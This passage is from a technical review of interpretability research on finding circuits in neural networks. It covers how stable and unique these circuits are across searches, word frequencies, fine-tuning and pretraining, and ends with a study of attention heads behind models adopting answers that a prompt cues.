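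The study covers one model and one task. It may overstate the disagreement between careful analysts, since options that are defensible individually may not be defensible in every combination. The uneven loss of specifications also affected the result, because over half of those that survived used comprehensiveness, an evaluation measure that almost never rejected a circuit. On the other hand, the grid contains only options from one software library, and other methods would add further disagreement. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the experiment on Pythia-160M.

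### Which object a study reports

Even a single search can yield several circuits, depending on what the researcher chooses to report. Sheng and Fu studied transformers trained to predict the next step of a formal proof. They reported the result in three ways: as a compact circuit that preserves the prediction, as a broader graph that also keeps the surrounding structure for reading, writing and routing information, or as the smallest subgraph that keeps the loss below a limit. They also varied whether a head's query and key counted as one part or two.

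Edge overlap was low and depended on these decisions, sometimes falling to the level of a random baseline. The set of selected attention heads stayed stable, which is possible because two circuits can connect the same heads through different edges.

A claim about which heads belong to a circuit may therefore hold up even when a claim about how they are wired does not. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that whole heads and MLP blocks recur across examples far more than neurons do. But coarse descriptions are also more likely to agree by chance, so they need their own random baseline. They are also not always stable, as Mahale's statements about layers show.

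### Reducing the noise in the scores

One remedy is a better estimate of each edge's importance. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by the average slope. Wu and colleagues point out that the signal may not change evenly between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), multiplies the slope at each step by the change that occurs during that step. For a signal a that goes from a₀ on the corrupted prompt to a_K on the clean one in K steps:

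EAP-IG score = (a_K − a₀) × (slope₀ + slope₁ + ... + slope_{K−1}) / K

CEAP score = slope₀ × (a₁ − a₀) + slope₁ × (a₂ − a₁) + ... + slope_{K−1} × (a_K − a_{K−1})

They give an example in which the difference changes the ranking. Two branches add up to the output, and the input moves in three equal steps:

| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in signal at each step | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |
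| Slope at each step | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| True effect on the output | 2/3 | 1 |
| CEAP score | 2/3 | 1 |
| EAP-IG score | 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |

Branch 1's signal changes most during the second step, when the output does not respond to it. EAP-IG gives that change the same average slope as the rest and ranks branch 1 first, although branch 2 has the larger effect. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, which leaves the order unchanged.)

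Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks those branches by the effect of patching them. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, but later components transform the sum, so the guarantee does not extend to the whole network.

To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task and searched each subset for a circuit. They covered IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, keeping templates separate. The CEAP circuits overlapped about as much as the EAP-IG circuits or more. They were not consistently more faithful, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to patching, because once the edges outside the circuit are held at their corrupted values, the remaining signals no longer follow the path along which CEAP scored them.

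CEAP can only reduce the noise that comes from the approximation. If an edge matters on some prompts and not on others, even an exact score will vary with the sample, and only more prompts or a narrower task will reduce that variation.

### Keeping only the edges that survive

A researcher can also accept that searches vary and report what their results have in common. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does this for pruning thresholds. It starts from an attribution graph, which shows how transcoder features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. It prunes this graph under several settings and gives each edge a stability score, the share of settings under which the edge survives. Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit, other edges with a score of at least 0.5 count as possible alternatives, and the rest count as noise.

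The settings have to differ in more than strictness. If each one is stricter than the last, every circuit contains the next, and the consensus is just the circuit from the strictest setting. Parekh avoids this by varying two thresholds independently, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many edges and another does the reverse.

Across nine settings, the circuits for the same prompt had an average overlap of only 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. The consensus circuits retained 81% and 89% of the graph's total edge weight, respectively. In a patching test on 20 prompts, moving the consensus nodes' activations from one prompt to another shifted the output towards the other prompt's answer by 19.4 on average. The shift was 6.8 for random nodes and 34.2 for all nodes kept under at least one setting.

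Other comparisons are weaker. On Gemma, the consensus beat a random choice of the same number of surviving edges on 37 of 50 prompts with nine settings, but on only 20 of 50 with five.

*CIRCUS* also tests a narrow kind of stability, since the prompt, the scoring method and the attribution graph stay the same throughout. Edges that survived all 25 settings had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only one. The consensus is thus largely a list of the highest-scoring edges, which is sensible if the scores are right but does not guard against errors in them.

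### What a certificate covers

*Certified Circuits* varies the data instead, and offers a mathematical guarantee. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability p and runs an ordinary search on what is left. It does this 1,000 times and estimates each component's inclusion probability, the share of runs in which the search selects it. With a threshold τ, the rule is:

- if the inclusion probability is above τ, the component is certified as in;
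- if the probability of exclusion is above τ, it is certified as out;
- otherwise the method abstains and leaves it out of the circuit.

The guarantee holds for any r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example and

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the researchers used 50 images per class, with p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula gives 1.17, so the certificate covers one edit.

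The method deletes any given photograph in 60% of runs, so replacing one photograph can affect the search in at most 40% of runs. A component with an inclusion probability above 0.95 will therefore still have one above 0.55. After two replacements, only 36% of runs are sure to be unaffected. The probability could then fall to 0.31, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The paper's theorem states that a certified component's status stays the same after the edit, but the proof shows only that the majority of runs stays on the same side. A component whose inclusion probability falls from 0.96 to 0.56 still has a majority, but it is now below τ, so the method would abstain and drop it. Components on which the method abstained have no guarantee and could enter the circuit. One edit still cannot turn a component certified as in the circuit into one certified as out, or the reverse.

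The certificate has a confidence level of 99.9% and applies to one network, one search method and one group of settings. It covers only which components the search selects, so faithfulness needs a separate test. The researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero in ResNet-101, an image classifier, and measured its accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. They also tested the circuits on three harder collections: photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong (ImageNet-A), objects in unusual settings (OOD-CV) and blurred images (ImageNet-C). The table shows the best accuracy across all circuit sizes and the share of the network's channels in the circuit that achieved it.

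| Images | Full model | Standard circuit | Certified circuit | Channels, standard | Channels, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate. They also did better than circuits chosen by a simple majority of the same 1,000 runs, so the benefit comes partly from abstaining and not only from averaging. But the accuracy figures in the ImageNet row come from the same images as the search. The researchers also tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would score 100% on the crocodile class. A circuit that gets 94% where the full model gets 7% is hardly a faithful copy of the model, and it may have gained accuracy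 by losing the channels that support other answers.

The gain also depends on the search method. With two other ways of scoring channels, certification raised ImageNet accuracy by only one or two points. On a vision transformer, the best accuracies of certified and standard circuits differed by at most about two points.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits for IOI and greater-than had the same 100% accuracy as the standard ones, with 58% and 75% fewer edges respectively. The certificates here covered many more edits, up to 59 for one version of greater-than. The datasets had 100 prompts and p was as high as 0.99. At that value, each search used one prompt on average. A component has to recur in nearly all of these samples to be certified, so a large certificate is close to a strict test of consistency across examples.

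Running the whole procedure 40 times with different random seeds produced very similar certified ImageNet circuits, with an average overlap of 0.97. A thousand samples took only 2.4 times as long as a single search, because the method can compute each image's scores once and reuse them.

### Why a stable answer can still be wrong

More prompts and more runs reduce the variance of an estimate but not its bias, which is error in the same direction every time. A method that ignored the task and always returned the same edges would have a perfect Jaccard index. Wu and colleagues raised this possibility and checked that CEAP's circuits were faithful before counting their stability as an advantage.

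Less obvious biases have the same effect. If every corrupted prompt introduces a new name, the invented edge that boosts any newly mentioned name will score well in every bootstrap sample. It will also remain in the circuit under both strict and lenient thresholds, and after randomly deleting prompts, because the remaining prompts all have the same flaw.

In the image experiments, the standard search for the class "digital watch" included channels that respond to hands and wrists, and the certified circuit left them out. Random deletion can expose such a channel if some of the photographs lack a wrist, but if every photograph showed a watch being worn, the channel would be as stable as one for watch faces.

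A repeated search therefore tests only the sources of error that change between repetitions. A researcher has to change how the corrupted prompts are made to find out whether an edge depends on them, and needs a second scoring method with different weaknesses to find out whether the edge depends on the first. Agreement between two scoring methods is a much harder test to pass, as Li and Subramani's comparison of EAP-IG with relevance patching showed.

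## When different subgraphs count as the same mechanism

Two searches can disagree because of noise, but even a researcher who could test every subgraph without error might find several that satisfy all the criteria equally well. The criteria then cannot select one, a problem called non-identifiability. Overlap scores do not resolve it, because two subgraphs with low overlap could be separate mechanisms or incomplete descriptions of the same one.

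### Every circuit in a tiny network

Researchers can look for non-identifiability directly by testing every subgraph of a small enough network. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output has 18 connections, so a computer can test all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets of them.

A search for a mechanism can start with its location, by finding every subset of the network that gives the right answers and then listing the algorithms each could be running. It can also start with an algorithm, by looking for neurons whose activations match its steps. Makou and colleagues, who review work using both approaches, describe the non-identifiability it found as overwhelming. Small networks trained on Boolean functions contained several circuits that made no errors, each circuit had several possible interpretations, and several algorithms matched the activations of the same network.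 These counts grew steeply with network size.

A single circuit can have several interpretations because nobody knows in advance which activation values represent 1. Suppose a network computes XOR, and one hidden neuron has low activation when both inputs are 1 and high activation otherwise. The neuron computes NAND if high activation represents 1, and AND if low activation does. The description of the next neuron changes to match, so both interpretations predict the same outputs.

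Further tests also failed to single out one circuit in two XOR networks. In the first, which had two small hidden layers, several groups of neurons gave the right answer on all four possible inputs. With noisy inputs, one of the two best groups, P, matched the full network's answers slightly more often than the other, Q, but Q's raw output seemed to follow the network's more closely on one of the four inputs. Much larger inputs, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), produced no clear winner. In the second network, trained almost without noise, the tests gave conflicting results, as one circuit was more robust to noise and another coped better with large inputs.

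Interventions helped distinguish P from Q a little. When researchers changed a neuron inside the circuit to another ordinary value, P's output matched the full network's changes slightly better than Q's did. With extreme values, most circuits passed because the neurons' response levels off, so the test was uninformative. Ordinary changes to neurons outside the circuit had little effect on the behaviour, while extreme ones made every circuit fail.

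The last group of tests mixes a clean run with a corrupted one, treating the whole circuit as a single part:

| Score | Held fixed | Free to respond | Result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit, at its clean values | The rest, on the corrupted input | The clean answer returns |
| Necessity | The circuit, at its corrupted values | The rest, on the clean input | The clean answer disappears |
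| Completeness | The rest, at its clean values | The circuit, on the corrupted input | The clean answer does not return |
| Independence | The rest, at its corrupted values | The circuit, on the clean input | The clean answer survives |

Many circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only P had the highest score on the other two measures. However, P is only a group of neurons, and several ways of connecting them give the right answers. These variants tied on all four measures. Ties are likely with only four inputs, but a larger task would also have many more candidate circuits.

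*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* investigates which small networks have the most equivalent circuits. Wider hidden layers significantly increased this number, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness. Task complexity was a strong predictor. Simpler tasks left a single causal pathway but more redundant circuits.

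### Nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2

If width has the same effect in language models, they should contain a great many alternative circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for them in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their method learns which edges to keep in a small circuit. The circuit must do the task when everything else is set to zero, and the rest of the model must be unable to do it. They then repeat the search with a penalty for reusing edges.

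On indirect object identification (IOI), this gave two circuits, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041.

In theory, this is expected if every edge adds something to the answer, because a large network has so many subsets of edges that many of them must add up to nearly the same total. With contributions of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, the first and last edges add up to 6, and so do the second and fourth. Even more subsets pass when answers are scored only as right or wrong, because the total then only has to favour the right name. Chen, Jin and colleagues prove a version of this argument, assuming that contributions add up approximately linearly.

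They conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are active in the model during normal operation, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. When they removed the first circuit, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained, along with most of the model. Yet accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Either the second circuit needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the model's other remaining edges interfere with it. In both cases, the second circuit is not a backup that works without the first.

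The two circuits also share about twice as many edges as two random sets of the same sizes, which would have about 46 in common. In 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, which would practically never happen by chance. A circuit made of only those 11 edges was over 90% accurate.

One of them is a chain of three edges that is 86.7% accurate by itself. It runs from the input through the first MLP block to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. If the numbering matches that of Wang and colleagues, this head is one of the two that normally lower the logit of the right answer, which may explain how the chain works. Without its query and key inputs, the head attends equally to every token, and it lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The wrong name's logit would be lowered more because that name occurs twice. The intact model, in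 which the head attends selectively, does not solve the task this way.

When Chen, Jin and colleagues banned these three edges, the search could no longer find a good circuit for IOI as a whole. It still found good circuits for each of the two name orders separately, which they take as evidence that no edge is indispensable. But when the right name is always in the same position, a circuit can succeed by copying the name in that position, without detecting which name is repeated. Finding a good circuit for one order is therefore weak evidence of another IOI mechanism.

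A stricter test of faithfulness leaves fewer acceptable circuits. With EdgePruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.064 when only the right answer counted, and 0.340 when circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution. Chen, Jin and colleagues suspect that the extra overlap comes from edges that preserve the output in general and have little to do with the task.

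### One copying task, 75 circuits

Makou and colleagues kept the task and the search method the same and changed only how common the words in the prompts were. Each prompt has five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model has to produce the target word next. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the repeated five.

They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data, with 703 lower-case words and the same mix of word lengths in each band. For a fifth condition, the control, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They generated three datasets for each condition and ran ACDC on each dataset in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

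| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, a statistically reliable difference in every model. But most of the variation appeared even between two searches on the same band. The accuracy columns show the cross-condition transfer test, in which each circuit runs on inputs from conditions other than the one used to find it. Accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points. Makou and colleagues call this combination phantom specialisation, because the circuits look specialised for certain words but show little sign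 of computing anything different.

The edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions were not enough to do the task well. Alone, they recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

The heads known to copy repeated sequences were concentrated in the part common to all five conditions. Some of these heads attend to the previous token, while others, called induction heads, find the earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed. The common part contained every induction head in Pythia-1B and seven of the eight in Pythia-410M. This is the best evidence that the circuits describe one mechanism, because it is based on what the heads in the common part do as well as how that part scores.

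Another result is less informative than it seems. Makou and colleagues added each condition's specific edges to the common part and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on other conditions / gain on the same condition

In Pythia-1.4B, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in Pythia-70M. The paper concludes that edges specific to one condition help with all of them. But in every model, the gain on the same condition equals the whole gap between the common part and the full circuit. This suggests that the added edges were all the edges outside the common part, including many that other conditions also use. If so, the result shows only that whole circuits transfer, which the table already shows. Edges found for just one condition are mostly search noise, since only 1% to 2% of them recurred in all three searches.

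Circuits for rarer words also worked better on common words than the reverse, a difference the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits for the two more common bands were 72% accurate on rare words. The circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the other circuits' edges. A circuit for common words may therefore be a less complete version of the same mechanism, but the two circuits are not fully interchangeable.

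### Interchange interventions and a control with two mechanisms

An interchange intervention tests whether different inputs leave a model in compatible internal states. For example, the right answer might be "river" on one prompt and "table" on another. The researcher copies the residual stream at the last position from the first run into the second and checks whether the model now answers "river". In the four larger models, this worked at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, and the success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

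These figures come from the layer where swapping worked best. In three of the five models, that was the last layer, where the stream already contains the answer. Success there shows that the answer has the same format for rare and common words, but is little evidence about how the model computed it. The intervention also uses the full model, so it does not compare the circuits themselves.

To check that their methods could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not recall from the table, and ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse.

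In those six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The methods can therefore detect two mechanisms that give different answers. The control does not test whether the methods would detect two ways of reaching the same answer, which is harder and is the case that matters for the copying task.

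The transfer test could also have missed small effects. The smallest advantage on a circuit's own condition that it had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which Makou and colleagues attribute to patching with corrupted activations, because the advantage disappeared when they used zeros. But with zeros, the three largest models' circuits were close to useless, so there was little room for any difference. With averages, the advantage in those models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, though too variable to be statistically significant. A small real difference between bands therefore remains possible.

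EAP-IG selected quite different edges from ACDC and gave no consistent advantage. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands, and edges common to most conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in this experiment, so their larger size may be specific to the copying task.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

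Whether two circuits seem equivalent also depends on which edges carry clean signals during the test. In an edge-level test, only the selected edges do. In a source-level test, all of a component's outgoing edges do if the circuit includes at least one of them. If a head has 60 outgoing edges and two are in the circuit, an edge-level test keeps those two clean, while a source-level test keeps all 60 clean.

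Makou and colleagues evaluated the part common to all five conditions at both edge level and source level. Its accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% across models at edge level and from 51% to 99% at source level. Source-level accuracy was higher by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 in Pythia-1.4B. A small set of edges can involve many components, so a source-level test may restore a large part of the model. Two incomplete circuits can then look equally faithful because both use edges that neither search selected.

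A source-level score can support claims about which components matter, but not about their connections. Makou and colleagues recommend using the edge-level score as the main result and treating the source-level score as an upper limit.

### Can circuits be equivalent if they fail on different prompts?

Makou and colleagues' account seems to conflict with the near-zero kappa that Mahale found between circuits from different search settings. The two studies differ in several ways:

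| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying, in five Pythia models | IOI, in GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Search settings, wording and the sample of prompts |
| Circuit accuracy | 88% to 96% above 70 million parameters | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Test of function | Accuracy on other conditions | Agreement on individual prompts, corrected for chance |
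| Result | Accuracy falls by 1 to 3 points | Kappa of 0.015 |

Two circuits can transfer perfectly and still agree no more often than expected by chance. Suppose each is right on 90% of prompts and their errors are independent. Both score 90% on any large sample, so they transfer perfectly. But they agree on 82% of prompts, which is the chance rate, so kappa is zero.

Makou and colleagues' circuits may well be like this. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, close to the roughly 79% to 92% expected from the accuracies in the table if their errors were unrelated. The agreement is therefore no evidence that the circuits fail on the same examples, and kappa on the copying task could be as low as Mahale's.

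However, two circuits with a low kappa may still share a mechanism. When a circuit leaves out edges, the replacement values on those edges disturb its answer. Two circuits that leave out different edges can therefore fail on different prompts, even if the same heads supply the right answer in both. In Mahale's largest circuits, accuracy was about 95% and agreement 92%, but kappa was still below 0.05. With so few errors, kappa depends on the rare prompts where a circuit fails and is weak evidence of how it succeeds on the rest.

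High transfer does not establish a common mechanism either, since two different algorithms for copying a word would also do well on each other's prompts. A better comparison would change the same intermediate signal in both circuits, such as the one that marks a repeated name, and check whether their outputs shift by the same amount. Neither study compared circuits this way.

The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, with one search method and reasonably accurate circuits, changing word frequency mostly swaps edges that other edges can replace. Changing the search settings can produce circuits so different in size and quality that we have no reason to assume they are versions of the same mechanism. Mahale's result is therefore a good objection to treating every circuit that passes a threshold as equivalent, but it does not refute Makou and colleagues' account of the copying task.

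### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some uses of circuits require a unique answer, but others do not. In the audits Mahale has in mind, two different circuits can both be acceptable if they lead to the same written statement. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs more than a matching statement, because removing one route may leave another working.

Makou and colleagues instead suggest that a search samples from an equivalence class, a set of subgraphs that all do the same job. Chen, Jin and colleagues similarly treat each circuit as one of many valid realisations. On this view, researchers should describe what the subgraphs in the class have in common. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them select. In their experiments, combining searches this way raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

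It is hard to decide which subgraphs belong in the class. If accuracy on the test prompts is enough, the three-edge IOI chain qualifies nearly as well as circuits with hundreds of edges, although it probably gets its answers differently from the model. Membership should therefore also depend on how a circuit responds to interventions.

It also matters whether the class has several members because many subgraphs capture a single computation well enough or because the model has several independent pathways. Makou and colleagues say that their evidence supports the first explanation and is only consistent with the second. To establish the second, a researcher would have to ablate the circuits separately and then together, and show that the behaviour survives the loss of any one circuit but not the loss of all of them.

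A third response is to strengthen the criteria until fewer circuits pass. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trace some of the differences between runs to incompletely detected OR gates. If the search must include both inputs to such a gate, runs can no longer differ in which input they include. The XOR network and EdgePruning also show that stricter tests can reduce the number of candidates.

Stricter tests may still fail to distinguish between circuits, as they did with the XOR circuit's different connections. Parameter decomposition might separate such variants by examining the weights. But the choice between them matters only if they would respond differently to a test that nobody has run. If two descriptions of a network predict the same response to every possible intervention, choosing between them doesn't affect what anyone can predict or control.

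## Stability under fine-tuning

Stability under fine-tuning requires a circuit to persist through further training that leaves its behaviour intact. Such training changes the model's weights, so a circuit found afterwards may differ because the mechanism has changed, not only because the search is noisy. The criterion matters in practice because developers fine-tune nearly every model they release, while researchers found many of the best-known circuits in models that had only been pretrained.

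A circuit can keep the same nodes, the same edges or the same division of labour among its parts. Suppose head A detects a repeated name and signals head B, which copies the other name to the output. Training could change this circuit in several ways:

| After training | Same nodes | Same edges | Same division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signals B more strongly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A reaches B through a new head, C | Yes, plus C | No | Mostly |
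| Head D takes over A's job | No | No | Yes, with D in A's place |
| A still signals B, but marks the first name instead of the repeated one | Yes | Yes | No |

Overlap scores cover the first two columns. For the third, researchers can use transplants, either running the old circuit alone inside the new model or copying activations or weights between checkpoints (saved states of the model) to see whether the behaviour transfers. They can also analyse roles by changing one signal, such as the one that marks the repeated name, and checking whether the same heads respond in the same way before and after training.

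### What to compare an overlap with

Search noise lowers the overlap between checkpoints even if training changed nothing. Here are two invented cases in which every search returns 200 edges:

| Circuits compared | Shared edges | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Two searches of the old checkpoint | 150 | 0.60 |
| Two searches of the new checkpoint | 130 | 0.48 |
| Old and new checkpoint, case 1 | 125 | 0.45 |
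| Old and new checkpoint, case 2 | 40 | 0.11 |

Case 1 shows little sign of a real change. Its index of 0.45 means that more than a third of the edges differ before and after training, but two searches of the new checkpoint differ almost as much. In case 2, the index is too far below both baselines for noise to explain.

The repeated searches have to vary in the same way as the comparison between checkpoints. If a researcher uses the same prompts at both checkpoints but fresh prompts for each repeated search, the baseline includes sampling noise that the comparison lacks, so it will be too low and may hide a real change. Using the same prompts throughout does not remove all the noise, because a tiny change in the weights can move an edge's score from 0.501 to 0.499, below a cutoff of 0.5.

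### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. A prompt lists seven boxes and their contents, as in "The apple is in Box F", and the model must complete "Box F contains the". They traced the behaviour to 72 attention heads, leaving all the MLP blocks running. They then tested the same set of heads, without adjusting it, in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

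| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small added matrices (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. In the two arithmetic models, the old circuit outperformed the full Llama-7B model, so fine-tuning must have improved either the heads themselves or the signals they receive.

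New searches of the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. Even if training had removed none of the original heads, the Jaccard index would be only 0.41. The index cannot distinguish growth from replacement, so it helps to also report the share of the original circuit that survives.

Prakash and colleagues patched the heads' outputs from one prompt into another to find out what the heads do. Suppose the first prompt asks about its third box, and the second has different boxes and objects and asks about its first. The model will answer with the object in the first prompt's third box if the patched heads carry the object itself, and with the second prompt's third object if they carry a position. One group of heads fetches the object, and two others mostly detect and pass on its position. These roles were the same in all four models. The fourth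 group did not respond clearly to any of the tests, so its description is based on its attention patterns.

They also introduced cross-model activation patching, which gives two models the same prompt and copies a component's output from one model to the other. Copying the object-fetching heads' outputs from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level. This does not show that training improved those heads, since their outputs also reflect any improvements earlier in the network. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position is more informative, because Llama-7B's own later heads then have to use the signal. This also raised accuracy substantially, so the two models evidently encode position in compatible ways.

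### Heads that change jobs

Pretraining changes a model far more than typical fine-tuning does, so it is a harder test of stability. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia models at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which made the model more likely to predict the next item in a sequence ("12" after "11"), lost this function towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer began to perform it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady.

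To see whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues concentrated on IOI. At each checkpoint, they selected heads by how they behaved, so a new head could fill an old role. They then calculated, for each step of the algorithm:

importance of a step = effect of ablating the heads with that role / effect of ablating everything that could feed the next stage

If ablating the role's heads causes a loss of 1.5 logits and ablating everything upstream causes a loss of 2, the step scores 75%. The heads that write the answer scored above 70%, the other steps generally scored above 50%, and no score changed dramatically after the circuit formed. The mechanism kept its division of labour while some of its nodes changed. Under an overlap score, those node changes would count as instability.

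This test detects only the known algorithm. If a step scores 60%, some other process supplies the rest, and that process could change unnoticed. The overlap results are also hard to interpret, because the IOI searches used only 70 prompts and had no baseline from repeated searches. Larger models had more stable sets of nodes, but the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed considerably even late in training.

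### Learning a task the model could not do

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that earlier studies used tasks that the models could already do fairly well. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic and similar tasks at which it was poor, and compared circuits at successive checkpoints. For nodes or edges, their change rate is

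change rate = (1/n) × sum over the n steps between checkpoints of (number changed / number in the initial circuit) × 100%

Suppose a circuit starts with 100 nodes and 1,000 edges. If 10 nodes change in one step and 6 in the next, the average rate of change for nodes is 8% per step. If 250 and then 150 edges change, the rate for edges is 20%. In the three tasks shown in the main text, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly rewires the existing parts, producing a new circuit rather than the old one with a few additions.

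The ratio alone is weak evidence, because a node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. If a noisy search dropped each edge with 30% probability, a node with four edges would lose all of them less than 1% of the time, so edges would change much more than nodes even without training. The formula also counts an edge that leaves and returns as two changes, although the final circuit is the same as the first.

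Other evidence makes it less likely that the changes are pure noise. The number of changes fell during training, whereas constant noise would have kept it steady. When Wang and colleagues gave more trainable parameters to the layers whose edges changed most, accuracy improved by an average of 2.46% over standard fine-tuning of similar size. They also repeated the search on altered data without changing the model. This is close to the baseline needed for the comparison, but they did not subtract the result from the change rates.

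Their finding is compatible with that of Prakash and colleagues. The circuits found before fine-tuning were mostly over 80% faithful to the model, but the model usually got the answers wrong, so there may have been no working mechanism to preserve.

### Eight heads behind several biases

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed one mechanism through successive stages of post-training. Language models often give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B". The study used four kinds of hint, or cue: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an example that gives the same question a wrong label. A flip is a multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly without the cue but answers with the cued option when the cue is present.

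Gupta and colleagues replaced the outputs of eight attention heads at the last token with the same heads' outputs on the prompt without the cue. This reversed 92% of flips in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while replacing the outputs of eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The 92% may be inflated, because a fifth of the flips in the Llama test had also been used to select the heads. But in the two models where they tried it, replacing the outputs of heads selected on three cue types reversed 60% to 98% of the flips caused by the fourth. In Qwen-2.5-14B, replacing the outputs of the eight best heads reversed only 44% of flips, so the mechanism is more spread out there.

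The labels Gupta and colleagues gave the heads are less secure. "Readers" attend mainly to the cued option's letter, and "writers" affect the answer while mostly attending elsewhere. But a head might attend to a letter because the model is about to choose it, so attention does not establish the head's role. They tested the path from readers to writers in only one model, Gemma-2-2b. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 flips, but only one when the writers were held fixed. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10, and three with the writers fixed, so the path is not specific to the readers.

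#### What alignment adds

If alignment had taught these heads to follow cues, restoring their pretrained weights should weaken the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues copied the query and output weights of three readers and three writers from the pretrained model into its aligned version. In Tulu-3-8B, the share of cued prompts answered with the cued option was 80% before the copy and 81% to 82% after it, including in variants that replaced one whole attention layer. In Gemma-2-2b, the share fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%. To check that copying weights can change behaviour, they copied the first 12 layers of the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one, which raised the pretrained model's share from 21% to 90%. But a copied head receives input from layers that alignment has changed, so the test shows only that the difference is not in those heads' query and output weights.

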